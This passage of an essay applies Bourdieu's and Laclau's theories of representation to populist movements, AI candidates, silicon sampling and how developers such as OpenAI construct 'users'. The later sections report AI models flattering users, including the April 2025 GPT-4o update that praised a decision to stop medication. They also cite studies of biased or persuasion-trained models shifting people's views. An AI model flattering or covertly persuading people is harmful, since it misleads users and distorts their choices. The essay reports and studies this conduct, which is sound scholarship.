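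In 2016 Podemos allied itself with United Left, an older party with Communist roots, and together they won about a million fewer votes than they had separately six months before. Errejón, who wanted a broader appeal, lost that argument to Iglesias and left in 2019. By the time Podemos entered a Socialist-led coalition government in January 2020, its alliance's share of the vote had fallen to about 13 per cent. Like Perón after his return, it now had to make decisions that disappointed some of its supporters. In the European election of 2024 Podemos won little more than 3 per cent.

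A follower of Laclau can say that Podemos declined because it stopped speaking for the people and became one more party of the left. A follower of Bourdieu can answer that most of its voters had always been young, urban and left-wing, so it never united people who were far apart in social space. But new parties also often lose votes as a crisis fades, and small parties often lose them in coalitions. The 2015 vote shows that people who applied the theory could build an organisation able to act. Four voters in five chose someone else, however, and a person can vote for a party without identifying with the people it claims to speak for, so the vote does not show that they built a people.

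### A movement that refused spokespersons

Bourdieu believed that people with little power can exist as a group only through a spokesperson. If he was right, a movement that rejects spokespersons should soon fall apart. The French Yellow Vests are a good test. The movement began in November 2018 as a protest against fuel taxes, and thousands of its members occupied roundabouts across the country.

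Hayat (2022), in *Unrepresentative Claims*, examines what the best-known Yellow Vests said about their role. Early on, eight people called themselves "official communicators" and insisted that they were only messengers. After two of them met a minister, the group refused further negotiation and dissolved. Yellow Vests in the small town of Commercy warned in a video that spokespersons would make everyone else passive, an argument very close to Bourdieu's. When Ingrid Levavasseur, a nursing assistant, announced that she would stand in the 2019 European election, other Yellow Vests attacked her so fiercely that she withdrew. Two lists that claimed to represent the movement won 0.54 and 0.01 per cent of the vote.

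According to Hayat, the leaders who lasted were usually those who said things like "I represent only myself". By saying this, they signalled that no party or union was speaking through them. They looked like ordinary citizens, and since the movement consisted of ordinary citizens, they could stand for all of it as a part stands for a whole. The claim also freed them from control. Jérôme Rodrigues, who had become a symbol of the movement after losing an eye to a rubber bullet, was asked why he was going to a left-wing party's summer camp. He replied that he was not a leader or representative, so nothing prevented him from debating with anyone he liked.

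Bourdieu would probably recognise an extreme form of the oracle effect here, since a Yellow Vest who denies being a spokesperson is even more modest than the priests and party officials he described. Journalists still put her on television, and viewers take her for the movement. Because she holds no post, members cannot vote her out as they could a general secretary.

Hayat concedes much of this. He writes that movements need spokespersons to exist, especially in the media, and that these leaders owed their position largely to the movement having no procedure for making decisions together. In 2019 Yellow Vests held four national assemblies to create one, and none of the most prominent figures took part. But Hayat disputes that speaking for a group requires delegation. He supports his case with well-chosen statements from leaders but does not count how many leaders made them. He also mentions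 an exception, the lawyer François Boulo, who sought a mandate through an online vote. Boulo failed to get it, but other Yellow Vests do not seem to have attacked him for trying.

Even so, Bourdieu's reply doesn't explain everything, because the roundabouts were full before the eight communicators appeared. Anyone could wear a yellow vest and write their own slogan on it, so the vest could stand for many demands without a leader's name, whereas Laclau would expect such a mixed movement to need one. In December 2018 the government dropped the planned rise in fuel tax, although it had nobody to settle with. The Yellow Vests clearly had a sense of belonging and could block roads together, but they could not strike a bargain because nobody could promise the government that the protesters would leave the roundabouts.

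### Making a group or making it visible

If French engineers and sales managers had been growing closer since the 1920s, because large firms gave them neighbouring offices and similar worries, the unions of 1936 would have announced a group that was already forming. Historians would have trouble telling this apart from Boltanski's account, because most of their documents come from organisations, and a few dozen managers complaining together over lunch don't keep minutes. Likewise, until the census included a question on Hispanic origin, there was little national data on whether Mexicans in Texas and Cubans in Florida were becoming more alike.

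To tell the two possibilities apart, a researcher would have to measure people's sense of belonging before any spokesperson appeared, and also follow similar people in places where none did. Researchers can make this comparison in experiments, but only over minutes or days. The Yellow Vests came together too quickly for anyone to have measured their sense of belonging beforehand.

Making a group visible can also help to form it, as the local paper did for Anne's bus users. It then matters whether people would have found each other anyway, and whether the group would have had the same members. French engineers might well have organised without the word "cadre", but it is less likely that they would have shared a pension fund with the sales managers.

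## Can an AI system be a spokesperson in Bourdieu's or Laclau's sense?

In every case so far, the spokesperson was a person or an organisation run by people, but neither theory quite requires this. Bourdieu calls the spokesperson a sign that can talk, which describes a chatbot more literally than he meant it. Laclau thinks a people can unite around a word or an image. An AI system could therefore speak for a group in principle, but whether one does depends on how people treat it.

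### Who is speaking?

Suppose a nurse asks a chatbot whether hospitals should pay more for night shifts, and it replies that most people think we should. She may wonder who is making this claim. It could be the developer, which built the chatbot and promises on its website to serve everybody. It could be the procedure the developer used to find out what people value, such as paying them to judge which of the model's answers were better, or inviting members of the public to discuss how it should behave. Or it could be the model, which generated the sentence.

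If the nurse complains, the company can reply that it has no position on night shifts. The people who took part in the procedure may never have discussed nurses. The model may generate an apology and the opposite opinion, but this doesn't affect the answer the next person gets. A union official who voiced the model's original opinion at a meeting would have to defend it or take it back in front of everyone.

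### An office, recognition and the power to mobilise

For Bourdieu, a spokesperson needs an office, recognition from the group and the power to mobilize its members. A developer has an office, but its users did not create that office, and its owners decide who fills it, much as the Church appoints a priest without asking the parish.

Recognition is more doubtful. A journalist who wants to know what users think may well ring the developer, because users have no association of their own. The press quoted M. Bayet, the president of the Société des agrégés, for much the same reason. But users have only opened an account, which does not mean they accept the developer as their spokesperson. A developer can show a message to millions of people in an afternoon, which few unions could do, but this mobilises them only if they act on it.

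A consultation meets almost none of Bourdieu's requirements for a spokesperson. In 2023 OpenAI invited teams to design a "democratic process" in which a "broadly representative group" would discuss what rules AI systems should follow. It said the first experiments were not meant to be binding. The political scientist Henry Farrell objects, in Programmable Mutter's *The AI democracy debate is weirdly narrow*, that the public has not delegated anything to such a group. Its members don't report back to the public, can't commit it to anything, and have probably disbanded before anyone outside can complain to them. Drawing on Pitkin, Farrell argues that an assembly chosen to resemble the population gives information about people but does not act for them.

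The participants are therefore not spokespersons in Bourdieu's sense, but the company can use their conclusions to become one. If it says it is only doing what the public asked, it makes the same modest claim as the priests and party officials Bourdieu describes. The participants will have dispersed by then, so they would find it hard to contradict the company.

The model's name outlasts any particular version, as an office outlasts its holders, but nothing the model generates commits a group to anything. Its authority, where it has any, is closer to an expert's than to a delegate's. *Truth from the machine* argues that harmful ideas about identity may gain public credibility when people treat AI as a scientific authority. Bourdieu imagined a speaker who combined the authority of the masses with that of Science. When a model that many users believe to be impartial states what most people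 think, its statement has a little of both kinds of authority.

But a spokesperson's "we" is best at forming a group when it is said in public. At a union meeting, each member hears it and sees that the others have heard it too. Each nurse reads a chatbot's "we" alone, perhaps in different words from the others. A thousand nurses could read it and still be what Bourdieu calls serial, in the same position but not in touch with one another.

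### Refusal, an enemy and attachment

Laclau's conditions for a movement are refused demands, an adversary and emotional investment. A developer has trouble leading such a movement because its users usually bring their demands to it, as the residents of the shanty town do to the council. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI replaced an older model, GPT-4o, in ChatGPT. Users who had grown fond of it protested, and within days the company brought it back for paying customers.

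GPT-4o was what these users wanted back, not their spokesperson. They had a demand that had been refused, an adversary and strong feelings, and they rallied around its name, but they made the case for it themselves. Since they mostly wanted the same thing, the name did not have to stand for a chain of different demands.

A consultation tends to keep a chain from forming, because participants take each question on its merits, which Laclau calls the logic of difference, and the organisers hope for agreement, not for an enemy. A frontier also lasts only if people stay on one side of it, whereas a model can denounce the oligarchy on request and defend it a minute later for somebody else.

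### The Synthetic Party

Some Danish artists nevertheless gave a machine a constituency. In spring 2022 the collective Computer Lars and the MindFuture Foundation, a non-profit for art and technology, founded the Synthetic Party. Its figurehead was Leader Lars, a chatbot that anyone could message on Discord. According to Vice's *This Danish Political Party Is Led by an AI*, the founders built it on the policies of Danish fringe parties since 1970 and meant it to represent the values of the 20 per cent of Danes who do not vote.

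The step from fringe parties to non-voters is strange. The party's creator, Asker Staunæs, told Vice that its data came from people who had "formed a political vision of their own" but lacked the money to realise it. Somebody who starts a party, writes a programme and seeks signatures is among the most politically active people in the country. A non-voter may be angry with the existing parties, but she may also be ill, content or bored by politics. So the founders attributed the opinions of people who care a great deal about politics to people who mostly keep out of it.

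Non-voters could in principle have corrected the chatbot, because the founders collected what people wrote to it and planned to use this text in further training. Anybody else with an internet connection could have done the same, including foreigners who had no vote in Denmark.

The programme included a universal basic income of 100,000 kroner a month (about $13,700), more than twice the average Danish salary. Staunæs accepted that many of the policies might contradict one another. The fringe parties had wanted very different things, and all they obviously shared was the lack of a seat in parliament. This looks rather like Laclau's chain of equivalence, except that voters were mostly the ones who had rejected these parties, so the adversary that refused their demands was the Danish people.

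Laclau also expects one demand to come to stand for all the others. The Synthetic Party blended the texts instead, which left no particular demand that people could take to the town hall. The Peronists also wanted contradictory things, but many of them would have risked prison for Perón, while nobody seems to have been that devoted to Leader Lars.

The chatbot could not stand for parliament, so human candidates would have stood in its place, committed to "acting as a medium for the AI", as Staunæs put it. He said voters would have to believe that these people could interpret something valuable from it. This resembles the arrangement at Delphi, which gives Bourdieu's oracle effect its name. If the chatbot produced one policy one day and its opposite the next, somebody would have to decide which to put before parliament, and that person would be the party's real leader.

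The party needed 20,182 signatures to get onto the ballot, according to The Local's *Could next party in Danish parliament be led by AI?* (2022). Shortly before the general election of November 2022, it had 11. In 2024 it had ten signatures and 29 members on its Discord server. It's not clear whether even those few signatories were non-voters. There is no sign that the party led non-voters to meet, call themselves by its name or demand anything together. It portrayed them, but it didn't give them the belonging, shared will or capacity to act that a representative might create.

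This is a weak test of what a machine could do, because the founders may not have been trying very hard to win. Staunæs described the party to The Local as a way to "mimic and simulate the political process", and it was one of 230 Danish micro-parties, some of them jokes. The party does show that a claim to speak for people can gain recognition without their support. The state registered it and journalists in several countries reported on it, so it had an office and some outside recognition, but it lacked the backing of the non-voters it claimed to represent.

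### AI Steve

In Britain, the businessman Steve Endacott stood for the Brighton Pavilion seat in the July 2024 general election under the name AI Steve. He had lost a local election in Rochdale as a Conservative in 2022, and he ran Neural Voice, the technology company behind the AI Steve campaign. Euronews' *Meet AI Steve the UK's avatar election candidate* (2024) reported his complaint that the established parties were "out of contact with the UK population".

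Voters could become "creators" by talking to an AI version of Endacott on the campaign website and proposing policies. Others could sign up as "validators" and spend a few minutes a week rejecting bad ideas. According to The Conversation, Endacott promised to sit in parliament himself and take forward any policy supported by more than half of those voting. On paper, he would have had no will of his own, which would have made him the opposite of Bourdieu's spokesperson.

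But AI Steve was already taking political positions before the election. *Election Q&A with Steve AI* (Booker-Lewis, 2024) published the candidate's answers to questions from Brighton voters. In them, AI Steve supported renationalising the water companies and raising national insurance from 8 to 12 per cent, and opposed a Royal Mail depot at Patcham Court Farm. The answers switched between "Smarter UK", the party that Endacott was setting up, "they" and "we", and a reader could not tell how many people in Brighton, if any, the "we" represented.

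Even if every policy had come from the public, somebody would have had to prepare the proposals for a vote. Forty people who complain about parking may want residents' permits, cheaper car parks or fewer cars. Whoever designs the software that turns their complaints into one proposal has already done part of a spokesperson's work, and creators and validators would have trouble seeing that work. The Conversation also questioned whether voters could understand how AI Steve had processed their suggestions, and asked who would answer for its mistakes. Endacott is the obvious person, since he would have held the seat and voters could have removed him.

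AI Steve came last of eight candidates. UK Parliament's *Election for the constituency of Brighton Pavilion on 4 July 2024* records 179 votes out of 52,363, or 0.3 per cent, against 257 for the Official Monster Raving Loony Party. About 22,000 registered voters did not vote. The Social Democratic Party's candidate, who had no chatbot, won only 184 votes, and small parties and independents seldom do well in a seat with a large Green majority, so the result does not show that people objected to the AI.

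A follower of Laclau would have expected little from the method anyway. It put each proposal to a separate vote, so someone who wanted lower rents had no reason to support someone who wanted a shorter wait at the doctor's. The campaign did name a kind of adversary, a political system that Endacott called broken. But it asked people for a few minutes a week, which is better suited to people who want less involvement in politics than to people who want to fight an opponent.

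### A proxy for everyone

AI Steve collected many people's proposals in one system. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025) imagines giving every citizen her own system instead. It would learn her opinions, ask her when it was unsure, and perhaps one day debate and vote for her in a legislature of millions of such proxies. It is as if each of Hobbes's forty households had hired its own solicitor. The landlord would still get forty letters, though they would be better written, and any unity the households had would come from the rule for counting votes.

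The essay concedes that political preferences "are created through the process of education, discussion, and debate", so a proxy that skipped the debate might leave its owner with little opinion to represent. This would be the main difficulty for Laclau, since the wish that led the man with a good well to carry a bucket for his neighbours would not have appeared in a record of his past opinions. The essay also suggests proxies for children, animals and future generations. An animal can't authorise a proxy any more than Hobbes's bridge could authorise an overseer, so the people who instructed the system would decide what the animal wanted.

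### Models that answer as members of a group

Researchers and companies already use models to stand in for groups in a more modest way. In silicon sampling, they tell a model to answer a questionnaire as, for example, a woman in her thirties, repeat this with many other descriptions, and treat the answers as survey results. Users of the method often want to know what a particular group thinks, and it is much cheaper than asking people.

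Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2025), in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, compared four models with 3,200 human participants across 16 demographic identities. The models misportrayed groups, often producing what outsiders imagine a member would say. One reason is that text on the internet seldom records who wrote it. When a user tells a model to answer as a blind person, its answer may draw more on what sighted people have written about blindness than on what blind people have written. The models also flattened groups, giving answers that varied less than those of real members. Training favours likely answers, and the most likely answer for a group leaves out the members who disagree with it.

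Other evidence supports silicon sampling. According to *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026), Argyle and colleagues showed in 2023 that models given demographic descriptions can reproduce overall patterns in American political surveys. Models do even better with more information. Joon Sung Park and colleagues gave a model transcripts of two-hour interviews with about a thousand Americans and had it predict how each would answer a long social survey. Its predictions were 85 per cent as accurate as the participants' own answers when they retook the survey two weeks later.

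The accuracy is uneven, though. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) cites earlier research in Singapore by Tan and colleagues, who got more accurate results for young, male, Chinese and Christian personas and much less accurate ones for Malays aged 35 to 44. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) warns that averages can look right while the differences between subgroups are wrong.

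Suppose, for example, that half of a town votes left and wants higher taxes, while the other half votes right and wants lower taxes. A model could reproduce the split in votes and the split in tax views, yet generate a population in which half the left-wing voters want lower taxes and half the right-wing voters want higher taxes. Half of the simulated people would then hold a combination of views that nobody in the town holds.

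Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, devised a test for this. They took 100 questions from each of two American surveys, with 2,594 and 5,453 respondents, and had six models answer as people with various combinations of age, sex, education and other traits. For each real respondent, they found the simulated person whose answers were most similar overall and measured how much the two differed. They then took the 95th percentile of these differences, which reflects how badly the simulation missed the people it covered worst, and divided it by the same figure for real respondents compared with one another. A score of 1 means the simulated people resemble the real ones as closely as another sample of real people would, and a score of 1.25 means the difference is a quarter larger.

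The six models scored between 1.20 and 1.28 on one survey and between 1.28 and 1.37 on the other. A crude statistical method that drew each answer separately from the real percentages, as in the town above, did better than all of them, with lower scores of 1.16 and 1.25. A second method, which also used the links between pairs of questions, scored 1.04 and 1.09. The comparison favours the statistical methods a little, because Kumagae and Kaneko fitted both to the same people they were trying to match, and because most of the models were small or cheap. With larger models or more reasoning, some results matched or beat the crude method, but none matched the second.

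The models also erred in different ways. On one survey, Meta's Llama 3.3 generated people who were all fairly close to some real respondent but clustered around typical views, so unusual respondents had no counterpart. Kumagae and Kaneko detected this flattening with a quite different method from the one Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson used. On the other survey, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 tended to generate people unlike anyone who had answered.

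### Why a wrong portrait does not make a group

A model that describes Malays or blind people wrongly does not thereby create a new group under the old name. Suppose the council that cancelled the last bus on route 12 asks a model to answer as the bus's three hundred passengers, and the model answers as three hundred students who want to go dancing on Saturdays. The nurses who also rode the bus are missing from the council's spreadsheet, but they still exist, and they have gained no new name, opinion or ability to act. The council has an inaccurate version of what Bourdieu calls a class on paper.

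Suppose the council announces a "Night Life Pass" for these passengers. Some of the real students buy it, start to think of themselves as night-life passengers and protest when the council tries to withdraw it. The portrait has helped to make a group, because the council acted on it and the students took it up. An accurate portrait could have done the same. Mexicans, Cubans and Puerto Ricans in the United States did mostly share a language, but the officials and broadcasters who counted them together still helped to make them Hispanics.

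None of these studies could have detected a model's output helping to make a group, because the real respondents answered their questionnaires without seeing what the models generated in their name. To test for this effect, a researcher would have to show people a model's description of their group and measure whether they came to resemble it or identify with it more than similar people who had not seen it.

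Simulated respondents could also keep a group from forming. The council answered Anne's letter because one correspondent was easier to deal with than three hundred. If it could have used a model to simulate the passengers' opinions in a few hours, it would have had less reason to answer her. Without a reply, she would have had no invitation to pin up at the bus stop, and the eleven people might never have come to her kitchen.

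## Do AI developers find "users" or make them?

A council that simulates its passengers can avoid consulting them, but AI developers do consult real people when they train a chatbot. Many of these people, though, are paid to judge answers to somebody else's questions. In the usual method, learning from human feedback, people choose which of a model's answers is better, and the developer trains the model to produce more answers like those. The best-documented early case is InstructGPT, a family of models that OpenAI described in March 2022, eight months before it released ChatGPT.

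### From forty judges to one score

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. OpenAI chose them partly by how well they handled sensitive material and partly by how often they agreed with the researchers in a trial task. People who disagreed a lot with the researchers were therefore less likely to be hired as judges.

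The contractors first wrote good answers, and OpenAI trained its GPT-3 model to imitate them. They then read requests that customers had typed into an OpenAI test page, along with some that contractors had written, and ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each. A ranking of nine answers contains 36 pairs, so one contractor could supply a lot of data quickly. The contractors had to judge the answers by what they thought the customer had wanted, not by their own preferences. They followed OpenAI's written instructions and could ask the researchers about difficult cases in a shared chat room.

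OpenAI used these choices to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any answer a score. If one answer scores *d* points higher than another, the estimated probability that a judge would prefer it is 1/(1 + e^(−*d*)), which is 50 per cent when *d* is 0 and about 73 per cent when *d* is 1.

In the last step, the main model answers more customer requests. The reward model scores the answers, and no person judges them at this stage. Training then makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the model close to its earlier version, because a model trained too much on the score can produce high-scoring answers that people dislike.

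The instructions given to contractors who judge a model's answers can affect the result as much as the contractors themselves do. InstructGPT was asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, and it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that it hedged partly because they had told the contractors to reward humble answers. A user who noticed the hedging might have assumed that other users liked it.

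The score also leaves out why a judge chose an answer. *Beyond Preferences* (Bell, Neubauer da Costa Schertel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two replies to a nonsense request, "I have a flurk in my glooben!" The judge preferred the longer reply because she found the shorter one a little snarky for asking the user to rephrase the question in English. A model trained on her choice alone might learn to write longer replies, as if she had wanted more detail.

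### An average that fits nobody

Suppose that 100 judges compare three answers to a man who asked whether his short story is any good. The answers are blunt, gentle and mixed. Fifty judges like bluntness. They choose the blunt answer over the mixed one 60 per cent of the time, since the two are fairly similar, and the mixed answer over the gentle one 95 per cent of the time. The other fifty have exactly the opposite tastes.

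When the developer pools the choices, the mixed answer beats the blunt one in 40 per cent of the first camp's comparisons and 95 per cent of the second's, or 67.5 per cent overall. It also beats the gentle answer in 67.5 per cent of comparisons, while the blunt and gentle answers tie. The reward model can fit these results exactly by scoring the blunt and gentle answers at 0 and the mixed answer at 0.73, the natural logarithm of 67.5/32.5.

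A user with these scores would like the mixed answer best and have no preference between the blunt and gentle ones. None of the 100 judges has those preferences. They all rank the mixed answer second and care most about whether the answer is blunt or gentle. Bourdieu's class on paper at least consists of people in similar positions, whereas this "user" combines two groups who want opposite things.

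Training can then exaggerate the result. In theory, the best trade-off between the score and the penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(score/β), where β is the strength of the penalty. If the three answers start out equally likely and β is 1, the model will give the mixed answer about half the time. If β is 0.1, it will do so more than 99 per cent of the time, even though nearly a third of the choices went against that answer. Even if 70 of the judges liked bluntness, the mixed answer would beat the blunt one by 56.5 per cent to 43.5.

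The mixed answer may still be a sensible guess when nobody knows which camp the man belongs to. If both camps had hated it, though, it would have scored worst. And if the developer announces that "users prefer balanced feedback", it attributes to users a preference that came from combining the two camps' judgments.

### Whom InstructGPT served

Ouyang and colleagues acknowledged that the preferences they used came from judges who were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia. The judges agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time, but usually only one judged each comparison, so the data seldom showed where another would have disagreed. The researchers also acknowledged that they had built in their own preferences by writing the judges' instructions.

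Customers affected the result through what they asked, but for most of the project OpenAI admitted customers from a waiting list that had started with its own employees. Customers also did not always want what their own users wanted. For example, a company might want a model that keeps people on its website as long as possible. Ouyang and colleagues wrote that they did not claim to have found the right source of preferences, and that no system could match everyone's preferences at once.

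InstructGPT's developers checked whether the model suited people other than its original judges. A second set of contractors, who had produced none of the training data, preferred it to GPT-3 at about the same rate as the first, so the model hadn't simply learned the quirks of forty people. But the new judges were hired through the same companies, so their preferences are weak evidence of what people in very different circumstances, such as a farmer in Senegal, would have preferred.

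### The user as a role

Developers now also publish documents on how their models should treat users. The October 2025 version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) defines a user as someone who uses an OpenAI product or an application that another company has built on its models. The word "user" is also a label on messages, used both for end users' input and as "a catch-all for data we want to provide to the model". When a company builds its own application, the model cannot determine whether there is any user apart from that company.

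The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which sets out the character and conduct the company wants from its Claude models, defines users similarly. Users are the people or AI agents who talk to Claude outside the standing instructions a business has given it, and whose requests Claude should give weight to. Their role in the conversation makes them users, whether they are human or AI. By default, Claude should treat a user as a fairly trusted adult member of the public. It should also look beyond the literal request to the person's further goals and long-term wellbeing.

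Neither definition describes a group. A user has a say in her own conversation, within limits set by the developer and often by another business, but being a user does not connect her with anyone else or give her a vote on those limits.

OpenAI revised its Model Spec in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their instructions. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) judged the old and new versions similar in philosophy and practice. But one change concerns the average user. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI removed most of its detailed rules about style, on the grounds that style should suit each person and that a user's comments and context are the evidence of what she prefers.

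This could help the man with the short story, who might get blunt criticism because he asked for it last time. It replaces one portrait of all users with a portrait of each. OpenAI limits how far the model may act on that portrait. In an example from Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions*, a committed Democrat who asks about a Supreme Court decision should get both sides' arguments unless he has explicitly asked for a partisan view.

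In another of Clubic's examples, a woman tells ChatGPT to stop her ordering sweets on impulse and later asks it for a chocolate pudding. Under OpenAI's rule, the model should check with her once and then place the order. She wants the pudding and also wants not to want it. OpenAI created neither wish, but its rule determines how much the model should resist the order for the sake of the earlier one.

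### The flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the model praising absurd business ideas and, in one case, a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on 28 April. At the time, about 500 million people used ChatGPT every week.

On 2 May, OpenAI explained that the update had added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons beneath ChatGPT's answers. It said that this and other changes had weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check. The company's own tests had looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update beforehand seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because the results from users were favourable. It later called this the wrong decision and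 said it had relied too much on short-term feedback.

The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings came from actual users, so the update did not rely, as InstructGPT did, on contractors guessing what users wanted. But a thumbs-up shows only that someone liked an answer when she read it. A woman might enjoy being told that her business plan is brilliant and be furious six months later, when she has lost her savings. Most people who read an answer press neither button, and those who press one may differ from the rest.

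### The campaign for GPT-4o

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu, which set off a protest that brought the older model back that month. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted that the company had underestimated how much some of GPT-4o's qualities mattered to people, even though GPT-5 performed better in most ways. He also wrote that suddenly removing models people relied on in their work had been a mistake.

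On 29 January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said it had listened to some paying users who had said they needed more time to switch models for tasks such as creative work and that they liked GPT-4o's warmth. It said it had used this feedback to improve GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. By then several families had sued OpenAI, alleging that conversations with GPT-4o had contributed to suicides, so the company also had to consider whether some users wanted something that was bad for them.

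The campaigners, who used the hashtag #Keep4o, disputed OpenAI's description of them. Many said they wanted this particular model, not a warmer successor. About 20,000 people signed a petition. ChatGPT had around 800 million weekly users, so the figure of 0.1 per cent could still mean several hundred thousand people. Most users also could not choose GPT-4o, because they had free accounts, which did not offer it. OpenAI removed the model on the announced date anyway.

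The two episodes suggest that a developer cannot simply look up what users want. In April 2025 OpenAI had favourable clicks but also complaints, and it acted on the complaints. In February 2026 some people complained that they wanted GPT-4o, but OpenAI acted on usage figures showing that nearly everyone had moved on. Both decisions may have been right, but somebody at the company had to decide which kind of evidence should count, because the data did not settle it.

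In *"Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human"* (2026), Huiqian Lai analysed 1,482 posts from the campaign. She found that some people depended on GPT-4o for their work and others regarded it as a companion. She argues that taking away people's choice helped to turn private grievances into a collective protest about users' rights. In Laclau's theory, refusing people's demands has a similar effect.

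The campaign is therefore reasonable evidence that a group can form in opposition to a developer's account of it. Its members resembled the people Fossen describes, who accept that they belong to a group but answer "that's not who we are". Still, OpenAI supplied much of what they needed to form a group. It made and named the model, and by removing it gave everyone who missed it the same complaint on the same day. Some members had already met in online forums for people with AI companions, so the protest did not create all of their sense of belonging.

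The GPT-4o campaigners had a shared will but limited capacity to act. They could sign petitions and cancel subscriptions, but nobody could promise OpenAI that the campaign would stop if the company kept the model for another year. They also spoke only for people attached to GPT-4o, a small part of ChatGPT's users. Someone who found the model cloying had no reason to join and may never have heard of the campaign.

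### When the answers change the judges

Before GPT-4o existed, its admirers may have wanted company or help with a novel, but they learned to want its particular voice by talking to it. If a developer then treats their ratings as evidence of what users want, it is partly measuring the effect of its own product.

Shen, Knearem and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment*, reviewed more than 400 papers and concluded that alignment research often treats the task as fitting a system to fixed human goals. They argue that people's preferences may change as they use AI. Bell and colleagues add that judges can react only to the answers in front of them. If a model is already polite, for example, few judges will mention politeness, and a developer might wrongly infer that they don't care about it.

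Suppose a service has 100 users, half of whom like long answers, and the model gives everyone long answers. Each month, a tenth of those who still prefer short answers get used to long ones and come to like them. After six months, about 73 users like long answers, and a developer who surveys them may conclude that it had judged its users well from the start.

Suppose instead that nobody's taste changes, but each month a tenth of the remaining users who prefer short answers cancel. After six months about 27 of them are left, alongside the 50 who prefer long answers. In the survey, 65 per cent now prefer long answers. Here the developer has changed who its users are, whereas in the first case it changed what people like. To tell the two cases apart, it would have to follow the same people over time and include those who left.

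Experiments show that the first kind of change can happen with opinions, at least in the short run. Jakesch and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write a short post on whether social media was good for society. Some used a writing assistant that the researchers had secretly set to favour one side. These participants were more likely to argue for that side in their posts and to agree with it in a survey afterwards.

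The survey matters because people may accept a suggested sentence just to finish sooner. Williams-Ceci and colleagues found the same shift in later experiments with 2,582 people on subjects such as standardised testing and the death penalty. Most participants did not notice that the assistant was biased, and warning them about the bias did not remove the effect. Suggestions shown while people wrote also changed their views more than reading similar text did, so the information in the suggestions cannot fully explain the effect.

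Conversation can shift views too. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had nearly 77,000 people in Britain discuss political issues with 19 different models. Training a model to persuade raised its effect by as much as 51 per cent. A month later, more than a third of the change in people's views remained. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

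The researchers in all these studies had told the systems to take a side, which most developers say they don't want their products to do. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) examines flattery, which is closer to what happened by accident in April 2025. It reports two experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a real quarrel of their own with a model. People who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to make peace. They also rated the answers as better and were more willing to use the model again.

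A developer that trained on those ratings would get a model that flatters more. Its users might then become surer of themselves and rate flattery even higher. But Cheng and colleagues measured people's reactions after brief exchanges, and none of these experiments followed users through a whole cycle, in which their changed tastes became training data and the resulting model changed their tastes again. The loop is plausible, and researchers have found evidence for parts of it, but its strength in ordinary use is unknown.

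OpenAI recognised one danger of this kind in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 2026), which commits the company to training its models for the benefit of users and not for revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". This rules out treating every extra hour of use as proof of satisfaction. But someone still has to decide which hours are beneficial, and a lonely man who talks to ChatGPT every evening may disagree with the company about whether those hours benefit him.

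### What users bring with them

Much of what people ask of a chatbot has little to do with tastes the chatbot could have given them. A nurse converting a dose from milligrams to millilitres would need the right number even if no one had ever trained a model, and a wrong number is still wrong even if she has come to like the chatbot's tone. InstructGPT's training helped with needs like this. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time on tasks where the answer should have used only the text the customer supplied, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3.

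Developers therefore do find people with broken code, unfinished essays and worrying rashes, and these people can often tell whether the help worked. The claim that developers make users is strongest where nothing outside the conversation can correct a rating, as with style, companionship and opinions on disputed questions. Many requests fall between these cases. The man with the short story wants to know whether it is any good, which is partly a matter of taste, but he will also find out whether any magazine accepts it.

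Users can also complain or leave, responses that the economist Albert Hirschman called "voice" and "exit" in a 1970 book. Complaints helped to reverse both the flattering update and the first removal of GPT-4o. A company that loses customers to a competitor also has a strong reason to find out what it got wrong, whatever its reward model predicts.

Both responses work better for some users than for others. Someone who wants a cheaper chatbot can choose between several companies, but nobody who wanted GPT-4o in February 2026 could get the same ChatGPT companion from a rival. Hirschman also pointed out that when the customers who care most about quality leave first, the company loses the people most likely to complain. If the users who hate flattery cancel early, the remaining ratings will come from those who like it or don't mind it.

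## Does "the public" exist before an AI developer consults it?

Chatbots affect people who have never used one, so some developers have asked members of the wider public how their models should behave. The organisers of such a consultation have to decide whom to ask, what to ask and how to combine the answers. In *Public Opinion Does Not Exist*, Bourdieu (1973) argued that pollsters, by making these decisions, produce much of the opinion they claim to measure.

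### What a poll takes for granted

Bourdieu rejects three assumptions he finds in every opinion poll: that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions carry equal weight, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking.

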